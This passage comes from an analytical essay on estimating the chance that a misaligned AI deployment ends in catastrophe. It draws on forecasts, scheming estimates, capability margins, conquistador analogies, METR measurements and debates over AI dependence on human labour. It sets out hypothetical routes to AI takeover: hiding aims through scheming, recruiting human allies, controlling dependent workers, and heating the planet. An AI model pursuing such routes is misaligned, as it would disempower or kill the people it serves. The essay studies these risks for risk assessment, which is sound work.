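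This is twelve times the 0.005 from the premises, and both figures come from the same project in the same month. The extra 130 years must explain some of the difference. The two questions also concern different systems. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 but AGI only 40%, so they seem to have regarded AGI as more demanding and may have thought it more dangerous for that reason. Quoting 0.005 as their view of r without the 2070 deadline would therefore understate their concern.

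### Newer figures that give only a total

The most common figure in public debate is p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, people in AI safety give probabilities of AI takeover from under 1% to over 99%. Converting any of these estimates to r also requires P(M). Someone whose p(doom) is 10% might think that misaligned deployment is certain and that the defences will hold nine times in ten, or that misaligned deployment is unlikely but would almost always lead to catastrophe.

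An estimate of the total probability of catastrophe, P(C), can set a lower limit on r, the probability of catastrophe given a misaligned deployment. The estimate must cover only catastrophes that begin with such a deployment. The probability of a misaligned deployment, P(M), cannot exceed 1, so r cannot be smaller than P(C). This limit is useful only when the total is high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If everyone was thinking only of misaligned systems, r is at least 0.20 for the concerned group. For the sceptics it could be anything from 0.0012 to 1, so their figure does not show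 whether they thought a misaligned deployment was unlikely or expected defences to prevent a catastrophe after one.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the total risk of AI takeover at five levels of safety effort. His estimates rise from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled transition to very capable AI. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work, and under Plan C the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company works on safety with little support and limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort.

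An AI takeover involves a misaligned system almost by definition, so the lower limit applies here, and r under Plan E must be at least 0.75. That is close to Kokotajlo's value from the earlier reviews, although Greenblatt was estimating the risk in a world that had barely tried to prevent it. Plan A's 7% is much less informative. To use invented numbers, it could mean a 10% chance of misaligned deployment with an r of 0.7, or a 70% chance with an r of 0.1. Ten years of safety work would probably lower both P(M), by improving training and tests, and r, by improving monitoring and giving people time to respond. Greenblatt's totals combine the two effects.

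Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, have also published a Plan A, separate from Greenblatt's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list and a positive vision, not another prediction, so it contains no estimate to convert. Kokotajlo's 0.84 and Lifland's 0.68 from the reviews should not be treated as their views in 2026.

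### Forecasts with the wrong condition

Some forecasts, like r, are conditional, but on something other than misalignment. A 2023 survey asked researchers from leading AI conferences about the outcome if people developed AI that could outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The survey's condition includes cases where the AI does what its developers intended, so a respondent who answered 10% could have any r from 0.1 upwards, or a lower one if part of the 10% was for misuse by people.

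The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more recent and more detailed. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), researchers surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They asked this for a world of slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress by 2030, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were:

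| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are conditional on the speed of progress, which affects both P(M) and r because faster progress leaves less time to test systems and prepare for failures. The outcome also differs from C. A misaligned system could take permanent control without killing a tenth of the population, and people could use a perfectly obedient system to kill that many. So these figures do not set a lower limit on r.

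The same survey also asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Dividing the 5% for a global catastrophe under rapid progress by this 62% gives about 8%. This would be the chance that a serious failure grows into a catastrophe if both figures assumed rapid progress, but the 62% does not. The forecasters also mostly expected the smaller disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, with military systems next, and few of these would involve a system trying to gain power. The 8% is therefore closer to an average over all the ways in which AI can go badly wrong, which would be a poor guide to r for capable power-seekers.

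### Turning a forecast about scheming into r

Estimates of scheming are closer to what we need to calculate r. A scheming system hides its misaligned aims and pretends to behave well so that it can pursue them later. In one forecast that uses Greenblatt's five plans, the chance that scheming ever arises naturally is 56%. That number belongs with P(M), since it covers whether the problem arises and not what follows. But the forecast also estimates how capable the first scheming systems would be, which is roughly the mix of systems, P(k|M), that r depends on.

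If scheming arises, the forecaster puts 18% on it first emerging in systems below the level of a professional researcher, 37% at the professional level, 35% at the level of the best humans, and 10% in systems beyond any human. The forecaster calls these rough guesses. Scheming may also emerge some time before anyone deploys such a system with real influence.

To get r, an estimator has to add a chance of catastrophe for each level. The following chances are invented:

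| Level of the first scheming systems | Share, given scheming | Chance of catastrophe (invented) | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below professional | 18% | 1% | 0.002 |
| Professional | 37% | 10% | 0.037 |
| Best human | 35% | 40% | 0.140 |
| Beyond any human | 10% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.27 |

With these numbers, systems at the level of the best humans contribute more to r than systems beyond any human, because they are much more common in the mix. Halving the chance of catastrophe for the first group would lower r from 0.27 to 0.20, while halving it for the weakest systems would barely change r.

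## Judging how far the AI's capabilities exceed those of everyone opposing it

A misaligned system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, but its chance of causing a catastrophe also depends on the capabilities of those trying to stop it. A hacker who could have broken into almost any computer in 1995 might fail against modern defences. The quantity to estimate is therefore the capability margin, meaning the system's advantage over everything that would oppose it, including governments, companies, security teams and the AI systems working for them.

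### Why the comparison is with everyone

Most tests compare an AI system with a human expert, and so does Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. But a system that outperforms the best individuals may not outperform well-equipped organisations, which Carlsmith gives as one reason for hope. It may also be superhuman in only some of the domains it needs. He expects that by the time such systems are deployed, people will have much better tools for detecting and resisting misbehaving AI than they had in 2021. A system could therefore meet his definition and still be less capable than everyone opposing it combined.

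Kokotajlo describes a popular version of this reasoning, which he calls "the China argument", in a comment on his AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. According to this argument, China is far more capable than the most capable person yet can't take over the world, so an AI system would need to be enormously more capable than any person to do it. Kokotajlo thinks this rests on a mistaken picture of how conquest works.

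Sienicki and Sienicki write a similar comparison as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand and restrain them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, the gap between them, but the formula is a reminder that both terms change. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had room to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

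People and AI systems also count as opposition only if they are acting against the misaligned AI. As an invented example, suppose a misaligned system runs 10,000 copies of itself, and people elsewhere run 500,000 copies of equally capable systems that do what those people want. If all of those copies opposed the misaligned system, they would outnumber it 50 to 1. But if only 2% are looking for it, and the rest are writing software and answering customers, the two sides are equal in number. Counting the whole world as opposition assumes that the world has noticed the misaligned system.

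### What the margin consists of

Carlsmith lists many ways in which a misaligned system might gain power. They suggest five main components of the margin:

- Skill in particular domains, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and scientific research. In each one, what matters is how the system compares with its opponents at the time. Excellent hacking is worth little if the defenders have improved just as much.
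- Speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second. That does not make an AI system millions of times faster at thinking, because one useful step may take a huge number of cycles. Some experiments and construction work also take a fixed amount of time.
- Number of copies. Thousands of copies of an expert-level system could divide up a large job, as a company does, and this could close much of the gap between beating an individual and beating an organisation.
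- Coordination. Copies may share information and keep to a plan better than groups of people do.
- Secrecy. A system that nobody has detected faces less opposition, although large projects such as building factories are hard to hide.

More copies cannot always make up for a lack of skill. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. A system might also be far ahead in one domain and behind in another, so it is better to estimate its margin over its opponents for each route to power than to give a single overall figure.

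The size of an AI system's capability advantage affects whether it tries to take power at all. Carlsmith notes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make bids for power that would probably fail. If so, most failed bids will come from systems too simple to judge their chances, and stopping those systems readily could easily lead people to underestimate more sophisticated ones.

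### Take-off and decisive strategic advantage

Take-off is the transition from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith distinguishes several properties of take-off, which people often describe as simply gentle or explosive. A take-off is fast if it happens in a short time, discontinuous if it is much faster than past trends would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one group or AI system with far more powerful AI than anyone else. It may or may not involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which a particular system repeatedly improves itself. Either kind of feedback can fizzle out.

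Concentration of capabilities directly widens the margin between the AI and its opponents. Faster progress also widens it, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. With a six-month lead, a system is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every 12 months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every 2 months. These numbers are invented, and "twice as capable" has no precise meaning. A sudden jump in capability would leave defenders who planned around the old trend unprepared.

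A fast take-off need not produce a large margin, because several developers could improve very quickly but stay close together. A slow take-off gives defenders time to build better tools, which should narrow the margin. Carlsmith does not think a slow take-off guarantees safety, though. He thinks humans would be in a tenuous position if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power and drove most scientific and economic growth, however that came about. Those systems would all have an advantage over people, even if none had much of one over the others.

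The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI system, a government or a company. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability margin so large that the combined opposition cannot prevent a takeover.

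A catastrophe does not require a misaligned system to have a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how people run it. Many AI systems could likewise disempower humanity while competing with one another. An estimator who asks only whether one system could dominate the world will therefore underestimate r.

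Soares puts decisive strategic advantage at the centre of his thinking, and he thinks the contest favours an AI with no concern for humanity. People who want to end the danger need an action that stops other AI systems and leaves a good future intact. The AI has a much wider choice of actions because it does not care how destructive they are. If that is right, it could win without being more capable than its opponents. However, people have some advantages too. Carlsmith mentions that the world's infrastructure is built mainly for human use.

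### How the threshold determines r

Suppose a takeover succeeds if the capability margin m is above some threshold t, and fails otherwise. Then r is the probability that m is greater than t. Real contests also involve luck, but this simple version shows why estimates differ so much.

If an estimator's uncertainty about the margin follows a bell curve, with a central guess μ and a standard deviation σ, then

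r = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The results are:

| Where the estimator puts the threshold | r |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the central guess | 2% |
| One standard deviation above | 16% |
| At the central guess | 50% |
| One standard deviation below | 84% |

Two estimators could agree completely about how capable the system will be and how strong its opponents are, and their values of r could still differ by a factor of 37. This would happen if one thought takeover required a margin two standard deviations above their shared estimate of the margin, and the other thought it required one standard deviation below that estimate.

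The table also shows how quickly r can change, which is why an estimate of r needs a date. Suppose the central guess rises by one standard deviation a year because AI systems improve faster than the defences. The first estimator's r would go from 2% to 16% after one year and to 50% after two, with no change in their view of what a takeover requires.

In practice nobody knows where the threshold is. If uncertainty about the threshold is as large as uncertainty about the margin, and the two are independent, the difference between margin and threshold has a standard deviation √2 times that of the margin alone. The first estimator's r then rises from 2% to 8% and the second's falls from 84% to 76%, so their estimates differ by a factor of about 10 instead of 37. An estimator with an extreme r should therefore check whether it comes from being sure about the threshold, since there is little evidence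 that could make anyone sure.

### How much room there is between great damage and takeover

The margin a system needs to do great damage is a second important threshold. The gap between the two thresholds determines how often people will see a terrible but recoverable failure before an irrecoverable one.

Soares thinks that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage, but unable to kill everyone, must fall within a narrow band of capability, and that AI developers may pass through this band before anything goes wrong. This is because the usefulness of thinking can jump as its quality slowly improves. For example, somebody who understands 90% of how to build a new technology does not get 90% of its effects. Progress that looks steady from the inside could therefore take a system from harmless to overwhelming very quickly, in his example over a weekend.

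Carlsmith expects more gradual progress, as with aeroplanes, which at first flew only hundreds of feet and took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also expects developers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and to deploy new systems slowly and in limited settings. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made the related argument in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice misaligned aims well before they become catastrophic.

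Carlsmith and Soares disagree partly about which abilities would come first. Carlsmith finds it harder to tell a convincing story of sudden takeover without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability. Persuasion, economic success and seizing conventional weapons seem to him less likely to be enough. Soares thinks it is nearly settled that an AI could gain decisive advantages mainly by thinking. A reader sceptical of the technologies Carlsmith describes has reason to put the takeover threshold well above the damage threshold.

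Estimates vary widely for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith gave it 40%, the superforecasters 5%, and Soares 95%. Besides giving a single figure for catastrophe, Soares quickly estimated all six premises, and his estimates for the last three (95%, 95% and 100%) multiply to an r of 0.90.

The bell curve can turn these answers into distances between the capability needed to do a trillion dollars of damage and the capability needed to take over. Suppose each person's central guess for the margin is exactly the level needed for that damage, and only capability decides what happens next. Soares's 95% then requires a takeover threshold just 0.06 standard deviations higher. Carlsmith's answer requires one 0.84 higher, and the superforecasters' answer one 1.96 higher. None of them reasoned this way, and answers to the fifth premise also reflect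 views about how people would respond, but the calculation shows how close the two levels must be to justify Soares's figure.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith partly conceded the point and said he was thinking of raising his estimate for the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might usually also be worlds where takeover is possible.

### Small forces that conquered large empires

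Kokotajlo uses history to argue that taking over the world requires less power than people think. He is responding to a view he attributes to the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, that it requires more power than everyone else has combined.

Kokotajlo concludes from three conquests that a small force can win with technology and cunning that are better, but not much better, than its opponents'. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the capital of an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and ruled through him for a time. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannon. The conquerors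 won even though they knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves.

Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and, by one account, between 60% and 90% of the population within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that an empire reduced by 90% still vastly outnumbered the invaders. Barnett thought this underestimated the damage, because a society that has lost most of its people and leaders cannot organise a defence. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, at first cautioned that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories, and writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion has not changed.

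Another reader questioned whether the technological gap was modest. He quoted a military historian who thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology, and that Portuguese warships could beat almost anything else in the Indian Ocean. If the historian is right, these cases show that a huge advantage in one domain can make up for weakness in others, not that a small advantage is enough.

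We also cannot tell from three victories how often such attempts fail. Kokotajlo argues that he did not choose only successful conquests, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But to estimate r, we would want the success rate of small forces across many wars, which is why Barnett suggested a broad survey of military campaigns.

I think the most useful lesson is that Cortés never faced the combined strength of Mexico, because he had recruited much of it. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies, so the Spanish were little more than 1% of their own side. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could likewise begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which relies on AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers.

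Comparisons with other species are weaker evidence. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should fear more intelligent machines. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people can shape the systems they build.

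### What the 2026 measurements say about the margin

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and defines each task's length as the time it took the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

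*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers publicly available models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, in roughly 20 months.

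This is good evidence about skill in some domains, but it compares a model with one person working alone, so it does not show how a model would do against an organisation or against people using equally good models. It is also relevant to Soares's narrow band. Even if an AI needed four more doublings to go from being able to do great damage to being able to take over, developers would achieve them in a little over 14 months at the current rate.

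The tasks are also mostly ones with answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of judgement in the update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for judging an AI's advantage over its opponents because taking over the world has no checkable answer. A system would have to make long plans with little feedback and judge how people and governments would react, which is close to the diplomatic skill that Kokotajlo credits for the conquerors' success.

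In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what models do in practice. Data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI shows much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle in real internal work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published comparable detail.

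The evidence on research speed comes largely from Anthropic, whose internal data METR examined between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

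There are reasons to doubt that research speed has doubled in a lasting way. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's published report omits most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the estimate unsurprising but acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

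Faster research means the margin between a model and its opponents could change more quickly, though it doesn't directly show that the model could defeat them. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead gives the same advantage that a six-month lead used to. A misaligned system that a company hasn't released might also be more capable than anything available to the people outside who would have to resist it.

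Tests of hacking, or of whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running, would give more direct evidence of the AI's advantage over its opponents if somebody is defending the computers. Breaking into an undefended practice network shows skill, but not whether the model could overcome opposition. A more informative test would give the defenders the best AI tools available and let them respond as the attack unfolds. Even that test would measure the AI's advantage for only one route to power, against defenders who knew an attack was coming.

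## Judging how much the AI still needs human labour and physical infrastructure

An AI system could be far better than its opponents at hacking, persuasion and planning, yet still run on machines that people have to power and repair. This dependence lowers r by an amount that depends on the type of catastrophe. A system that needs human workers has a strong reason not to kill them all, but much less reason not to take control of them.

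### What a running system needs

Data centres need constant electricity to run and cool their chips. People run the power plants and the grid, and they make and install replacement parts. According to an essay published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, AI also depends on a supply of new chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can carry out each step of making the most advanced GPUs, and these companies are spread across the world. Engineers learned much of the necessary knowledge on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

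The AI's supply chain extends well beyond chip factories. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, lists mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, the lithography machines that etch circuits into the wafers, and building data centres and power stations.

In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who works at METR, guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, agrees. Neither had a count, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and make one. A misaligned system that only wanted to survive might need fewer people, because it could run fewer copies of itself or compress itself into a smaller model.

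The AI would have to replace grid workers and repair technicians long before it had to replace chip makers. It would soon shut down if nobody ran the grid, but it could run for years without new chips. Suppose, for illustration, that every chip lasts exactly six years and that production stops today. If the existing chips are spread evenly across all ages, a sixth of them will still work in five years. If the stock has been doubling every year, about half will, because about half of today's chips are less than a year old.

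### Two ways dependence holds a system back

Dependence on human labour and physical infrastructure limits what an AI system can do. For example, a system without robots can design a factory but has to find people to build it. An estimator who has already reduced the capability margin for this reason should not also reduce r for it.

Dependence on human labour also gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which everyone on Earth falls over dead within the same second. The AI Impacts essay responds that the AI would be killing itself too, because the grid and the chip supply would fail without people. The AI might believe it could run everything alone, but it could not be confident without practising, and people would spot an AI learning to manufacture chips much more easily than one hiding its aims. It might instead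 force or persuade the skilled workers to cooperate, but winning over a great many people in many countries is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that people would see an AI building a conventional robot workforce and attack before the workforce was finished.

Both arguments assume that the AI has to prepare against people's wishes. Cotra, however, expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. A misaligned system could then learn the skills it needed with its owners' encouragement, and people would not attack robots they had bought themselves. The system also would not need to persuade most of the workers it depended on, because people such as power station engineers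 would go to work to earn a living, whatever software the electricity powered.

The incentive also works only on a system that cares about its own future. The AI Impacts essay accepts this, but adds that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources. The system must also judge its position correctly. If it overestimated what its robots could do, it might kill billions of people before shutting down.

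One reader complained that the essay did not try to see the problem from the AI's side and so missed obvious ways around the difficulties. The reader still agreed that a power-seeking AI would need a habitable Earth for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. It counted only the death of every human being as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

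They worked through three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule this scenario out.
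- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

The team used these scenarios to identify four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

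Human maintainers matter most in the pandemic scenario. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then be unable to hunt down the survivors. The AI Impacts essay makes a different argument, about whether the AI would want to start such an attack. If the RAND report is right, even an AI that did not mind dying would fail to kill everyone.

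Dependence offers much less protection in the heating scenario. The gases would go on warming the planet after the AI had shut down, and The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this route does not include running without human maintainers. Risk estimates should therefore treat slow, self-sustaining harms separately, although a system trying to survive would still have a reason to avoid causing them.

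The study gives no probability, and Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts help policymakers. The study does list conditions that an estimator can turn into questions. The fourth is the most useful here because people can observe changes in it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that those who take over a country seldom do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

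The ratio is a weak guide, because the German army was already inside the country. One reader correctly pointed out that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction and that the Observatory had changed the subject. But the Observatory's point still matters for r if catastrophe means permanent disempowerment, which might require far fewer capabilities than the four on RAND's list.

### Taking control while still needing people

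The Observatory suggests that an AI dependent on human labour could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, or manipulate what people see in the media so that they don't resist. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

Lee is far more sceptical than Cotra about robots but largely agrees with her here. He can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything humans do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would refuse to live like that.

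People would have real power if they refused to work for the AI, because it would need them. But they would have to know what they were working for and act together to use that power. An AI that had gained its position by running profitable companies might never give them an obvious moment to refuse, and they could lose control of the economy while still earning wages.

Dependence therefore affects the three end states differently:

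| End state | Would a dependent system harm itself by causing it? | Would the system's own shutdown help people? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Usually, because nothing would hunt down the last survivors |
| Irreversible collapse | Yes | Partly: the damage would remain, but nothing would stop survivors from rebuilding |
| Disempowerment | No, because people would keep working | It would not shut down, because they would keep it running |

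Dependence may make extinction less likely but disempowerment more likely, because a system that would otherwise have killed everyone might keep people alive and under its control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned system would cause extinction in 10% of cases and disempower humanity without extinction in another 20%. If dependence turned every extinction into disempowerment, the chance of extinction would fall to zero, but the chance that humanity permanently lost control would still be 30%.

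### How soon AI could sustain itself

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems were clever enough to run power plants but people still did the work, the systems might not be able to build enough robots in time.

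In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. His median is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Companies already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too, since human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. A person can also work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would never pay for itself.

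Lee also draws on his own experience. About six years ago, he wrote that small delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from everywhere.

If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, production doubled every year, and all the robots kept working, there would be about 20 million after ten more years, which is around the number of workers Cotra thinks AI now relies on. If production doubled only every two years, reaching that total would take nearly two decades. This is only an illustration, since robots could work around the clock and specialised machines could do many of the jobs. But it shows that a ten-year forecast depends on robot production growing very quickly from now on.

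Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed argument for fast growth. Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and asks how fast an economy could grow if it could also make its own workers. He uses US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand by reinvesting its output.

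He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy takes decades to double, partly because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. Getting to full automation would take longer. In his model of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

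Binder thinks robot bodies are already good enough. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-pronged hooks that have no sense of touch. Robots would also be cheap. If one costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

Binder's results partly address Lee's worry about repairs. A robot that wears out ten times sooner costs roughly ten times as much per hour of work, and Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth. But this doesn't help if the robots cannot do the repairs themselves or if nobody can make a good enough robot hand.

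Binder's estimate starts from the arrival of human-level AI, which he says could be in 2030 or 2050, so it doesn't forecast the date when AI will be self-sufficient. His tables record purchases, so they don't show whether a machine could learn what an experienced technician knows. Lee thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such workers' knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn faster by trial and error.

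Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Binder regards this as a minor obstacle. He argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He may be right about growth, but such an economy could still stop if the last workers disappeared. An AI that depended on people for 1% of the work would still have a reason not to kill them all. Rapid industrial growth could therefore arrive many years before self-sufficiency.

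Cotra also thinks the AI might not need human-like robots. A system much more intelligent than any person might design tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves and don't depend on most of today's industry. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would take decades. Nobody has much evidence either way, and their disagreement about it accounts for part of the gap between their forecasts.

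In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra breaks the change into stages. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can keep some production going with no people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the industry down more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way. No industry has reached adequacy. Without people to work on farms, today's tractors would sit idle, as ploughs would have in the year 1000.

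She expects AI research to reach adequacy, parity and supremacy before chips, power and the rest of AI production do. In research, adequacy could come in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If she is right, AI systems will for a time be much better than people at research but still need them to run the physical infrastructure. During that period, the chance of disempowerment would probably rise faster than the chance of extinction.

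### Estimating the effect for each end state and year

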